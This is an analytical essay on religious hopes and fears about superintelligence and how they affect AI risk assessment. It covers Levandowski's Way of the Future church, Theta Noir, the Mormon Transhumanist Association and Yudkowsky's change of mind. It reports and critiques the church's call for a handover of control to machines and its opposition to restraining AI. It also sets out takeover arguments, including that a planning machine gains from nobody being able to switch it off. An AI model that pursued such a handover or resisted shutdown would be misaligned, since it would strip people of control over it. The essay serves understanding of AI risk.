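# Faith in Superintelligence and the Assessment of AI Risk

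## Superintelligence, existential risk and what counts as religious

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Some people expect such a machine to end disease, poverty and perhaps death, while others expect it to end humanity. Critics have compared both groups to religious believers, and a few people have announced that they intend to worship the machine. These beliefs matter because governments, companies and voters have to judge how dangerous the technology is, and some of the people who advise them hold strong views about salvation or doom.

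In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future to worship an AI "Godhead". He told *Wired* two years later that what engineers are going to create "will effectively be a god", as Axios recalled in *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Elon Musk, who builds AI himself, has likened the work to summoning a demon. *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, an article in the German newspaper taz, describes the fear behind such talk, which is that a superintelligence could develop a will of its own, decide that people are superfluous and wipe them out. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, said in a 2025 Democracy Now! interview, *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, that those who expect utopia and those who expect extinction belong to two factions of one "AGI religion".

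Hao may be right about that, but nobody could work out the likelihood of human extinction from it. Going further requires knowing what a superintelligence is supposed to be, what "religion" means here, and what a good estimate of the danger would look like.

### Superintelligence, the singularity and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. OpenAI's definition of AGI, as quoted by Hao, is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such a system could still fall well short of the best human minds in mathematics or strategy. Writers often conflate the two, as taz does, and a forecast about one is then taken for a forecast about the other.

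Politics has recently made the word "superintelligence" even less precise. 72news.ru's *Фантасты объяснили разницу в страхах перед ИИ в Китае и на Западе* (2026), a Russian summary of a *New Scientist* piece by the writer Annalee Newitz, reports that President Trump signed an order in September 2026 to call the technology "superintelligence" instead of "artificial" intelligence. That usage would extend the word to every chatbot. The older, narrower sense, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the one relevant to human extinction.

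The singularity is the supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, traces the idea to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958 Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technical progress speeding up towards a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In the 1960s I. J. Good explained how this could happen. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design a better one, and so on, and its makers lose control of the process. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that the singularity would probably come within thirty years,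 and no later than 2030.

One can accept part of this without the rest. Bostrom, by CDAMM's account, rejects predictions of a singularity but takes the intelligence explosion seriously.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The loss has to be permanent. A war that killed a billion people would be worse than any in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it killed nobody. The definition isn't specific to AI and can also cover asteroids and engineered plagues. But the end of humanity was a religious subject long before it was a technical one, so anyone who warns of an existential risk will sound a little like a prophet, however strong or weak the evidence is.

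### Religion by content and by function

Scholars have never agreed on what a religion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Concept of Religion* sorts most of their definitions into two kinds. Substantive definitions are based on what people believe in. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor set the minimum at "belief in spiritual beings". Later writers widened this to include impersonal powers such as karma or the Dao, partly because a definition that leaves out Buddhism looks wrong to almost everybody. Functional definitions are based on what a set of practices does for people. Émile Durkheim and Paul Tillich both proposed definitions of this kind that do not require a god. Durkheim defined religion as whatever practices unite people into a single moral community, and Tillich defined it as whatever dominant concern organises a person's values.

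A programmer who thinks that a superintelligence will probably kill everyone might leave a well-paid job to work on preventing it, spend her evenings with people who have done the same, and weigh every other choice in her life against this work. Tylor would not call this religion, because she believes in future software rather than spirits. Tillich would consider it a clear case because of the place this work has in her life, and Durkheim would agree if her friends amount to a moral community. The choice of definition does not change her reasons for expecting disaster or how good those reasons are.

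Way of the Future gives nearly the opposite result. Its founding papers promised a Godhead and the worship of it, which seems clearly religious, but The Aquila Report described the young organisation as having no worshippers, doctrine, scripture or rituals. Whether the content of those papers counts as religious is also open to dispute. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack, wanting a definition that includes Allah and the Dao but excludes nations and economies, proposed that religions concern things that are not empirical and that no empirical thing has produced. Levandowski's Godhead would not qualify under this definition, even if people sincerely prayed to it, because it was to be produced by computer hardware and software.

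Some definitions of religion require both certain beliefs and a certain role. The chapter *Defining Religion* takes a different approach because the usual definitions either exclude religions without gods or include Marxism. It starts with people's religiosity, which it argues requires community, faith and imagination.

Hao uses the word differently again, calling the AI world quasi-religious chiefly because she thinks its convictions go beyond its evidence. In *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she told Scientific American that AGI is "a faith-based idea". This criticism bears on risk much more directly than any question about gods or rituals, since a forecast without grounds is a bad forecast. It also needs its own proof. Whether engineers can build AGI is a question about computers, and the answer may look different now from how it looked in the spring of 2025, when Hao gave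 her interview to Democracy Now!. Many theologians would add that religious people also have reasons for their beliefs.

### Worship, hope and fear

Three attitudes tend to get lumped together under the heading of AI religion.

Open worship is the rarest religious response to AI. An AI faith movement is a group that openly treats a present or future AI as an object of worship or a source of salvation. Way of the Future fits this definition by its own declaration.

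Hoping for salvation from technology is far more common than worshipping it. CDAMM calls this hope technological millenarianism, the belief that new technology will bring about the perfected world that Christians have expected from the Second Coming. People who hold it may be convinced atheists, but they expect machines to cure all diseases, settle social problems and perhaps abolish death. Hao met one such enthusiast, a researcher who told her excitedly that once AGI arrives, "Everything becomes perfect." She asked how it would feed people who have no food now. He was not sure, but thought it could help the middle class. When she asked how, he suggested cash payouts from the trillions of dollars that AGI would create, and she asked who would pay.

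Fear of superintelligence can also take an apocalyptic form, in which it arrives as a punishing god or a demon and ends history. Other fears of AI are different. Someone who worries that a badly tested system will crash a power grid is afraid of an accident, and even a fear of extinction can be matter-of-fact. The apocalyptic version adds a judge and a verdict, and often a sense that the time is already set. The same person can hold both this fear and the hope. taz describes superintelligence as always promise and threat at once, with the same executives advertising both.

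These attitudes may also be less universal than they seem in California. The Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan told Newitz, according to 72news.ru, that Chinese tradition has no single almighty God and treats its deities more like powerful neighbours with official duties. The Chinese therefore imagine AI as a tool, a bureaucrat, a helper or a member of the family. In his view, Americans ask who will save or condemn us, while the deepest Chinese fear is of arriving late for another industrial revolution. This is one novelist's generalisation about two very large countries, not a survey. But if he is even half right, the idea that AI will save or damn us comes partly from the culture of the people who hold it.

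### What a sound risk assessment contains

Risk analysts worked out their methods on reactors and railways, where nobody was expecting a saviour. The classic statement comes from two American consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They held that an analyst has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage:

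R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the harm it would do. Take the probabilities out and what remains, in their vocabulary, is only a hazard. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it in the *Queen Elizabeth* a small one. A good deal of talk about superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, describes a hazard and stops there.

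With what Kaplan and Garrick go on to say about evidence and decisions, and with the addition of a date, this yields six requirements for a sound assessment of the risk from superintelligence:

1. a causal path to harm, step by step
2. a probability, with a range around it
3. a time frame
4. a severity
5. the evidence that would change the estimate
6. the options for action, with their costs

When an argument lays out a causal path, critics can identify its weak steps and defenders can try to fix them. Hao complains that neither enthusiasts nor warners (people who think superintelligence could destroy humanity) can explain how today's AI would lead to the future they predict, but she reports a path that warners gave her. They argue that human intelligence is computation, so enough data and computing power will reproduce it. Digital minds can share what they learn perfectly, while people constantly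 misunderstand each other, so the machines will pull ahead. No species has ever ruled over a superior one, so AI will end up ruling us and may decide to get rid of us. The argument has gaps, especially at the last step, which doesn't explain where the machines' motive would come from.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that probability is needed precisely when data are scarce, because it measures a state of knowledge rather than a count of past events. This answers the common objection that nobody has the data to put a probability on disaster from superintelligence. To give the number a meaning, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent should be as confident of disaster as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower. The range matters as much as the number. One person may say 10 percent after weighing many scenarios and be surprised by any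 figure outside 5 to 20 percent, while another may say it because it sounds neither hysterical nor complacent.

It is easy to leave the time frame out of a risk estimate. In a paper on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell gives one simple definition of risk as the probability of failure "in a given time frame". TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that engineers usually state probabilities per year. Spread evenly, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent a year over ten years but about 0.1 percent a year over a century, and a sensible government might respond quite differently to the two. A forecast with a date, like Vinge's, can also be proved wrong.

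Severity needs its own column because multiplying it by the probability loses information. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive and an accident certain to kill 8,000 both give an expected 8,000 deaths. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to treat two such cases as the same. The difference is central to existential risk because extinction, unlike the accident, would leave no one to learn from it.

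Kaplan and Garrick weigh evidence with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new facts come in. They apply it even to disasters nobody has thought of yet, which they put in an extra category marked "other". The fact that no such disaster has ever happened is evidence. If disasters of some type strike at random at a rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT), so a long record without one is evidence against a high rate. Reactors have such a record. Superintelligence has none, so T is zero, the expression equals 1 whatever φ is, and the absence of disasters doesn't change the estimate. Estimates must instead rest on arguments, analogies and tests on weaker systems, which leaves unusual room for temperament. Kaplan and Garrick insist that two rational people with identical information should reach identical probabilities. When two well-informed people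 still arrive at 1 percent and 90 percent, it is fair to ask whether something besides the information, such as a faith, explains the difference.

The options come last because an assessment is meant to inform a decision. Kaplan and Garrick write, "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" People accept risks for their benefits, and only if there is no safer way to get them. So someone who wants to halt AI development has to account for the cures that would be delayed or lost, and someone who wants to speed it up has to show that going slower would not bring the same cures with less risk.

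An assessment can meet most of these requirements even when the public mood is apocalyptic. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would cause social and economic chaos, and CDAMM classes the episode among fears of a "technological apocalypse". But the path to harm was clear, because programmers had stored years as two digits and a machine reading 00 could not tell 2000 from 1900. Engineers knew to the second when the date would change, could set a test computer's clock forward to see what broke, and could rewrite the code. It remained unclear how likely and how bad the failures would be. Very little went wrong, but that alone does not show whether people had worried too much or repaired enough.

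A belief about superintelligence helps if it leads people to meet one of the six requirements better than they otherwise would, and hinders if it leads them to meet one less well. The same belief may do both, for instance by leading someone to work out a causal path in detail and then making her unwilling to name any evidence against it.

A person can usefully draw attention to a risk without estimating it well. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it. A warning helps that driver even if the person giving it is wrong about the hole's depth and learned of it in a dream. But someone still has to measure the hole before the town decides whether to put up a sign or close the road.

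## Groups that worship a future AI and what they say about its dangers

If faith in a superintelligence distorts people's judgment of its dangers, the effect should be easiest to see among people who openly worship one. There are few such groups, and Levandowski's church, Way of the Future, is the best documented. Theta Noir performs rituals for an AI that does not exist yet and describes them as art. The Turing Church and the Mormon Transhumanist Association are borderline cases, since their members hope that technology will make people godlike and do not worship an AI.

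### Way of the Future

Levandowski incorporated his church in California in 2015. According to The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, its tax records showed no activities, assets, revenue or expenses between 2015 and 2017. In May 2017 his employer, Uber, threatened to fire him unless he cooperated in a lawsuit over 14,000 confidential files that Google accused him of downloading. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which kept him as its leader until he resigned or died. Uber fired him later that month.

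The public learned of the church that September, after *Wired* found the state filings. Solon (2017), in the Guardian article *Deus ex machina*, quoted the filings' statement that the church was to "develop and promote the realization" of its Godhead. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina*, an essay on religion and science fiction, notes that by "realization" Levandowski might have meant either discovering a Godhead that already exists or building one. His remarks to the press about what engineers are "going to create" favour the second reading, the only one that involves engineering risk.

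The church's website was much less religious in tone. Its manifesto, copied into the internet forum thread *Way of the Future or artificial intelligence as a religion*, does not contain the word "god". It denies that supernatural powers exist and puts the age of the universe at 13.7 billion years. By 2019 the whole site had dropped the word "god", according to a remark that HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision* repeated for its readers in the US Congress. The manifesto promises a "peaceful and respectful transition" of control over the planet from people to "people + 'machines'". *One robot to rule us all*, from the Christian news site Eternity News, shortened this to a transfer from people to machines. That version omits the idea of sharing control, but the difference may be small, because the manifesto also foresees a path for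 machines to take charge as they become smarter.

The church dissolved at the end of 2020, according to state and federal records reported by Axios. Levandowski gave all of its $175,172, which had been in the bank since 2017, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. Futurism's *Artificial Intelligence-Worshipping Church Officially Shuts Down* reports that he still supports the church's mission and credits the Black Lives Matter movement with inspiring the gift.

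In November 2023 Levandowski announced that his Way of the Future church was back. He told Bloomberg that he wanted to help people form a "spiritual connection" with AI, and DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* (2023) is based on that interview. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a newsletter column on religious groups, repeated his claim that a "couple thousand people" had already joined.

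A reporter for The Revealer looked for them in 2024 and, apart from legal filings and press articles, found only a Reddit group with 342 members, which may have had no connection with Levandowski. The group posted a weekly prayer. The one for 9 October came from the Infinite Backrooms, a collection of conversations between chatbots. This puts the group closer to Robotheism and other beliefs built around existing AI than to a church that worships a future one. A moderator declined an interview because "it tells me not to speak to the press", and when the reporter asked whether "it" meant a press team, he said no. Levandowski's own press team also declined, and he had posted nothing about the church on X. He is therefore the only source for the figure of a couple of thousand.

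Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told The Revealer that only Levandowski could say whether he had ever been serious, and that a public figure can start out sincere and become manipulative, or the reverse. But the soundness of Levandowski's reasoning doesn't depend on his motives.

### Winning the machine's goodwill

Levandowski never published the reasoning as a formal argument. Pieced together from the manifesto and his interviews, it runs like this:

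1. Intelligence does not depend on biology, so people will eventually rebuild it in machines and scale it beyond human limits.
2. Whoever develops it stands to gain so much that nobody will be able to stop it.
3. The more intelligent party will end up in charge.
4. How the machines treat people will depend on how people have behaved towards them.
5. People should therefore win the machines' goodwill before the transfer of power.

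He illustrated the fourth step with a question that Gizmodo quoted: "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" He explained that people give their pets food, grooming and medical care, but feel differently about an animal that bites and barks at them. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, paraphrased the fifth step as saying that once AI becomes sentient, its development will no longer be up to us, and all we can do is make ourselves endearing. The church also planned to record who had helped with the transition, and for how long, so that machines could see "who is friendly to their cause".

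Someone who worries about becoming livestock under a superintelligence does not think it is harmless. The church's manifesto describes the creation of superintelligence, not human extinction, as inevitable, and it urges readers to be optimistic. Eternity News overstated the church's position when it reported that the church accepted as inevitable Stephen Hawking's warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race".

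The first step is the easiest to defend. Machines run faster than brains and copy data more accurately. Many people who fear superintelligence also accept this premise, as do singularitarians, who welcome the singularity but think people must work to make it safe.

The second step is much weaker. A large profit gives developers a strong motive, but governments sometimes forbid things that people want badly. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. The comparison isn't very close, because far fewer people want a cloned baby than want a machine that can do their work, but it does at least show that inevitability needs an argument. The manifesto adds that people should not want to stop superintelligence anyway, and anyone who accepts this has little reason to look hard for ways to stop it.

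Levandowski was more careful about handing over control in his work on automated driving, where he based how much control a machine should get on how well it performed. HillFaith reported that by 2019 he had come to think a human behind the wheel could be essential to safety during the transition to full automation.

The manifesto's third step leaves unclear whether people will give machines power or machines will take it. If people give it, they can also refuse, or wait until they have tested the machine. Courtesy would not be enough to keep the transfer peaceful if machines take it.

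The fourth step depends on the machine having particular motives, and Levandowski's comparison undermines it. People eat cows, which are docile, and pay vets to treat bad-tempered cats. Whether people treat an animal as a pet or as livestock depends much more on what they want from it than on how it behaves. If a superintelligence had a use for the land or energy that humans need, being polite to it might not protect them.

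The manifesto accuses people who want to stop superintelligence of anthropomorphism, or seeing human traits in nonhuman things. Yet it expresses the hope that the machine will treat humanity "like a beloved elder", and it compares the machine to a gifted child. Human children grow fond of their parents because they evolved to, but a machine will not develop such fondness unless its designers bring it about.

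In Levandowski's defence, engineers train today's AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of gratitude and fair dealing, and a system might learn some of both from it. But those traits would then come from the training, so the sensible response would be to study how training shapes a system's goals. The manifesto's only mention of this is a phrase about teaching the gifted child right from wrong, and it gives no method for doing so.

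Appeasement makes sense only if people cannot prevent the transfer of power and the machine cares whether they respect it. If they can prevent the transfer, they would do better to prevent it, or to check first that the machine is safe, than to make friends with the machine. If they cannot prevent it and the machine is indifferent to respect, their worship is wasted. The manifesto also opposes locking up or caging progress, so a society that took its advice would give up precautions that might have worked.

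The manifesto is thin as a risk assessment. It describes part of a causal path but gives neither a probability of harm nor a range. It predicts that machines will surpass people "relatively soon" but also warns that the whole process might take a very long time. It demands extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims but does not mention any evidence that would cast doubt on its own claims.

### Theta Noir and the Turing Church

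Theta Noir began in 2020 as a music and performance project. Its members later added symbols, videos, poems, movements and live rituals, all devoted to an imagined AI named MENA. In 2023 they launched an online game with an operating manual full of encrypted messages. In their mythology, MENA is a living intelligence that embodies everything that exists and will become a benevolent, all-powerful overlord and end inequality.

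It is hard to tell how much of this the members believe. Theta Noir's website calls the group performance art that creates "speculative counter-myths" to mainstream stories about AI. The anthropologist Beth Singler, however, classifies it as a new religious movement, and *Vice* called it part mixed-media project, part business capitalizing on AI hype and part New Age cult. These descriptions are compatible, since a ritual can be both art and worship.

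The important word in the MENA story, when it comes to danger, is "benevolent". An artist can simply decide that a character is kind, but an engineer building a real superintelligence cannot, and most of the worry about existential risk arises because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that kindness. A story about a kind overlord might still be useful if it got people to discuss which powers they would want any overlord to have. As a prediction, it assumes that the hardest part of the problem has been solved.

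The Turing Church is a loose, mostly online circle around Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and writer who used to work for the European Space Agency. Its name is a pun on the Church–Turing thesis, a principle in the theory of computation. Prisco's main hope, in his book *Tales of the Turing Church*, is that a very advanced civilisation, perhaps built by our descendants, will learn to use science to bring back the dead.

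This hope could make a believer more or less concerned about existential risk, depending on who they think can resurrect the dead. If aliens, or beings in some other time, can resurrect everyone who ever lived, then human extinction would be terrible but possibly reversible, and a believer might reasonably spend less on preventing it. If only our own descendants can do it, extinction would also deprive everyone who has already died of a second life, and the believer ought to spend more.

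### The Mormon Transhumanist Association and the New God Argument

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including death. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, combines it with the Mormon teaching that humans can become like God. According to the self-description in LittleSis' *Mormon Transhumanist Association*, the group is the world's largest network advocating the ethical use of technology and religion to expand human abilities, and is not a religious organisation. Its members can belong to any faith.

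The Mormon Transhumanist Association says more about danger than Way of the Future did. Its founding affirmation, which a Mormon blogger quoted in *The Mormon Transhumanist Association* (The Millennial Star), describes technology as one of the means God has ordained for immortality and resurrection. But members also accept a duty to "identify and prepare for risks and responsibilities associated with future advances".

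The association's best-known piece of reasoning is the New God Argument, which its co-founder Lincoln Cannon first formulated with Joseph West in 2008 and has revised many times. Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, does not claim to prove that God exists. He claims that anyone who trusts in humanity's superhuman future should also trust in something that may qualify as God. The argument has five premises:

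- Courage Assumption: human civilisation "probably will not become extinct before evolving into a superhuman civilization".
- Alignment Argument: either we probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilisation we "probably will centralize power", or superhuman civilisations "probably would be more compassionate than we are".
- Decentralization Assumption: as a superhuman civilisation we "probably will decentralize power".
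- Generalized Simulation Argument: either we probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilisation we probably will not create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history, or "a superhuman civilization probably created our world".
- Fecundity Assumption: as a superhuman civilisation we "probably will create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history".

The deduction first uses the Courage Assumption to rule out extinction in both either-or premises. The Decentralization Assumption then rules out centralised power, which leaves compassion, and the Fecundity Assumption rules out a future without emulated worlds, which leaves a creator. Cannon supports the Alignment Argument by reasoning that superhuman beings who share power would have to cooperate so extensively that they would in effect be compassionate. He supports the simulation argument by reasoning that if civilisations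 like ours go on to create many emulated histories, those will vastly outnumber the original ones, so ours is more likely to be emulated.

Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, showed that the deduction in a 2022 version is valid only if "probably" means more than 50 percent. He cites a survey in which most people took the word to mean 75 to 80 percent, but some put it as low as 45. At 45 percent, a statement and its opposite can both be "probable", so the elimination fails. The 2022 version stated the survival premise without "probably", but the 2026 wording includes it, so the condition now applies to that premise as well.

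Combining the two conclusions creates a further difficulty. *New God Argument (Version 3.3)* (Cannon, 2016) defines God as a superhumanity that is more compassionate than we are and created our world. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a superhuman civilisation created our world, and a 60 percent chance that such a civilisation would be more compassionate than we are. Each statement is then "probably" true, but the chance of a compassionate creator is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, so God in this sense probably does not exist. If the two figures are equal, each must exceed about 71 percent for a compassionate creator to be more likely than not.

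Wójtowicz also finds the step to compassion "hardly convincing", and asks towards whom superhuman beings would be compassionate. This is a good question, because people cooperate with one another on a huge scale and still keep pigs in sheds. Superhuman beings could also keep the peace among themselves through fear of retaliation, without compassion. His objection that superhumanity cannot both descend from humanity and have created it seems mistaken, though. An older civilisation could have created ours, which might later create others, just as a woman can have both a mother and a daughter. Cannon makes this clearer in his 2026 wording, which has civilisations in the plural.

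### Trust in survival as a forecast and as a resolve

The Courage Assumption matters more for AI risk than the theology does, because it denies that extinction is likely. Cannon (2010) called an earlier form of it the Faith Position in *Theological Implications of the New God Argument*, and it later became the Faith Assumption. He now concedes that the assumption may be false, but argues that until people know that it is, they can have practical or moral grounds for trusting it, "even to make it true".

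The assumption has very little support as a forecast, because practical and moral reasons for believing something are not evidence that it is true. Cannon's alternatives to compassion include two ways the future could go badly, extinction and a "singleton" (a single power that controls everything). But he excludes both by assumption and does not work out how likely either is or what might cause it.

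Faith that superintelligence will turn out well works better as a resolve to reach that outcome than as a belief that it is certain. Swearing to reach port can keep the crew of a leaking ship pumping when they would otherwise give up, while a crew convinced that the ship cannot sink may not bother to pump. Both crews say "we will make it", so an observer could only tell them apart by how they respond to a report of water in the hold.

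If "probably" means 75 to 80 percent, as it did for most people in the survey, Cannon's Courage Assumption leaves a 20 to 25 percent chance that humanity dies out before it becomes superhuman. Someone who believed that figure would have good reason to work on preventing extinction, and could do so without giving up any part of Cannon's argument.

However, the resolve cannot support all of Cannon's conclusions. Effort today might improve humanity's chances of survival, but it can't change whether a superhuman civilisation created our world, because that has either happened or it hasn't. Cannon could answer that this conclusion is also a matter of trust, and that he is only asking people to be consistent. That is a fair reply, but a person who finds a superhuman creator hard to believe in could be just as consistent if she kept the simulation argument and concluded that extinction is more likely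 than she had thought. Cannon's reasoning would then give her a reason to worry. Nick Bostrom, who devised the original simulation argument, left all the alternatives open.

Cannon may not mind this kind of scrutiny, since Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 5* presents him as seeing religion as a powerful social technology with both risks and opportunities.

### Money, publicity and influence

Way of the Future had enough money to pay a researcher for about a year. It left the money unspent for more than three years, then donated it to a civil rights fund, a cause unrelated to superintelligence. When Levandowski relaunched the church, he talked about giving people in rural America a way to "shape the public discourse" on how engineers should build the technology. The Revealer's reporter found no plan for this and no evidence that it was happening. *Vice* reported in 2023 that Theta Noir was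 itself looking for donors among the big technology companies.

"The church is how we spread the word", Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017. Newspapers on several continents covered the church, which had no website at the start of that year. Their readers learned that a Silicon Valley engineer wanted to worship an AI, and some may have thought about machine superintelligence for the first time as a result. The coverage gave them a striking image but no indication of how likely the danger was.

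The Mormon Transhumanist Association has a smaller but steadier audience. It shares news and blog posts and organises discussions, and Cannon has presented his argument at conferences. Churchgoers who would never read a technical paper on AI might learn about existential risk there from people who share their faith. The affirmation also commits members to persuading others to prepare for the risks of new technology, but it does not specify the risks or what preparation would involve.

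## How hopes of technological salvation led to the first warnings

Years before the Mormon Transhumanist Association began, a less religious group of transhumanists had singled out superintelligence as a danger. They wanted superintelligence more than almost anyone else did, and some came to fear it because they took it so seriously.

### The Extropians and Kurzweil

The Extropians were a small movement, strongest in the 1990s, whose members discussed AI, mind uploading and life on other planets on an email list. Max More (1998) defined extropy in *The Extropian Principles* as a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as people who try to increase it. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991, originally for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity, whether or not they acted on that belief.

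The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought the idea to a mass audience. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would come around 2045, that technology would extend human life indefinitely, and that people would merge with machines. The science journalist John Horgan called this vision religious rather than scientific, and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". Kurzweil answered that his predictions follow from data showing that computing power has long grown exponentially.

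That is a reasonable defence of his dates, but a curve of computing power does not show what goals the resulting machines will have. The promise of a merger makes the question seem unnecessary, because people who have become the superintelligence have no one else to fear. The question still matters if independent machines overtake humans before the merger is complete.

Vernor Vinge's *The Singularity* (1993), the essay that made the idea famous, predicted that the human era would end shortly after the first superhuman intelligence appeared, and asked whether people could avoid this or at least guide it. Some Extropians took the prospect calmly. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to their list in September 1998, asked, "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater"? The post acknowledged that extinction was possible, but hope distorted its estimate of the severity,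 and it did not count extinction as much of a loss.

### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he told the list about his new web page on the singularity. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the page's "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Within weeks, members were arguing under the heading "Singularity-worship", so people inside the movement were already making the comparison with religion. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) responded with a technical definition of smartness.

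He later reconstructed his reasoning of 1997, with apologies for his memory, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, all outcomes are worth the same, and building a superintelligence does no harm. If it has one, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need something smarter to find it for them. Write p for the chance that life has a meaning, and D for the value of building a superintelligence in that case. The expected value of building it is then

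p × D + (1 − p) × 0

The second term vanishes, so only the case in which life has a meaning counts, and there Yudkowsky took D to be positive.

The flaw is in D, because Yudkowsky assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. Without that assumption, a superintelligence might know that human lives matter and still spend its time on something else. D could then be a very large negative number. Yudkowsky was good at finding such flaws in other people's arguments, but he later wrote that he had asked whether he was allowed to believe positions he liked and whether he was forced to believe those he disliked.

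By 2000 Yudkowsky was trying to organise a movement. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) narrowed Mark Plus's word "Singularitarian" to people who think greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work to create it. In the text, which he revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky holds out the possibility of "Apotheosis", or endless growth for every human being. He also insists that the singularity is a natural event that engineers will bring about, and asks readers with religious motives to keep those motives out of the engineering.

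His reasons for hurrying were practical. He argued that sooner or later someone would build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, probably one based on nanotechnology, and that a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He thought bans would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and delay would mean that people now living would die of old age. He wanted his four grandparents to live to see the Apotheosis.

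He did consider failure, in which superintelligences had no reason to be fond of people and broke them up into "spare atoms". But he thought even this "Shiva-Singularity" could be a goal for humanity to share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age.

Yudkowsky's own figures can be used to test his case for speed. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, which is about 55 million a year, or roughly 0.9 percent of the six billion people then alive. If a superintelligence would end all those deaths, a year's delay would mean 55 million more of them. But the delay would still save more lives than it lost if the extra year of work reduced the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.9 percentage points. So even someone who believed the whole promise and cared only about people already born needed to know how much a year of work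 would reduce that risk, and Yudkowsky's case for speed didn't include an estimate.

On 1 January 2000 he also published a plan to start an AI industry with open-source software. His announcement of it (2000) set a target date of 2010. "I intend to spend my life making it real", he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity*. That July he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build the AI.

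### How he changed his mind

Within eight months, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that intelligence would bring benevolence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features that he thought would make an artificial mind benevolent. At first he regarded this as a precaution. He recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he still did not know at the time whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

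He dated the break to 2002 and traced it, with some embarrassment, to a science fiction story he was trying to write. The plot needed a physical effect that forced a certain outcome to happen, with no mind behind it. Comparing this device with human intelligence and with natural selection, he noticed that all of them squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI would do so with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a ranking of those outcomes. In the notation of decision theory, it picks the action a with the highest value of

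Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

added up over all outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to the outcome, and U(o) is how highly the machine ranks that outcome. A more intelligent machine has a more accurate P. It may have any U at all.

Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. To the extent that the design made sense, the machine would have converted everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

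He described the effect on him in a sequel, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He had known for years that a superintelligence might go wrong, and had even argued that the risk was worth taking, but he had not felt that failure could happen. Now he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He also gave a less flattering reason for the delay, which was that people who want to build AI lose status among their peers if they admit they are not ready to write code.

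These recollections are Yudkowsky's alone, written six years later, and they read like a conversion story. He admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, and a reader remembered the change happening about a year earlier. But older documents support his general account. In the April 2001 text of the *Principles*, he still wants the singularity as fast as possible but concedes that the idea of Friendly AI has made things "a bit more complicated".

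### An argument without a religious premise

The argument that changed his mind does not depend on this history. A machine that plans needs a goal, and its skill at planning does not determine which goal it has. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more material and nobody able to switch the machine off. People need energy and material too. If the machine is far more capable than they are, they will lose the competition for these resources unless its makers have given it a goal that protects them.

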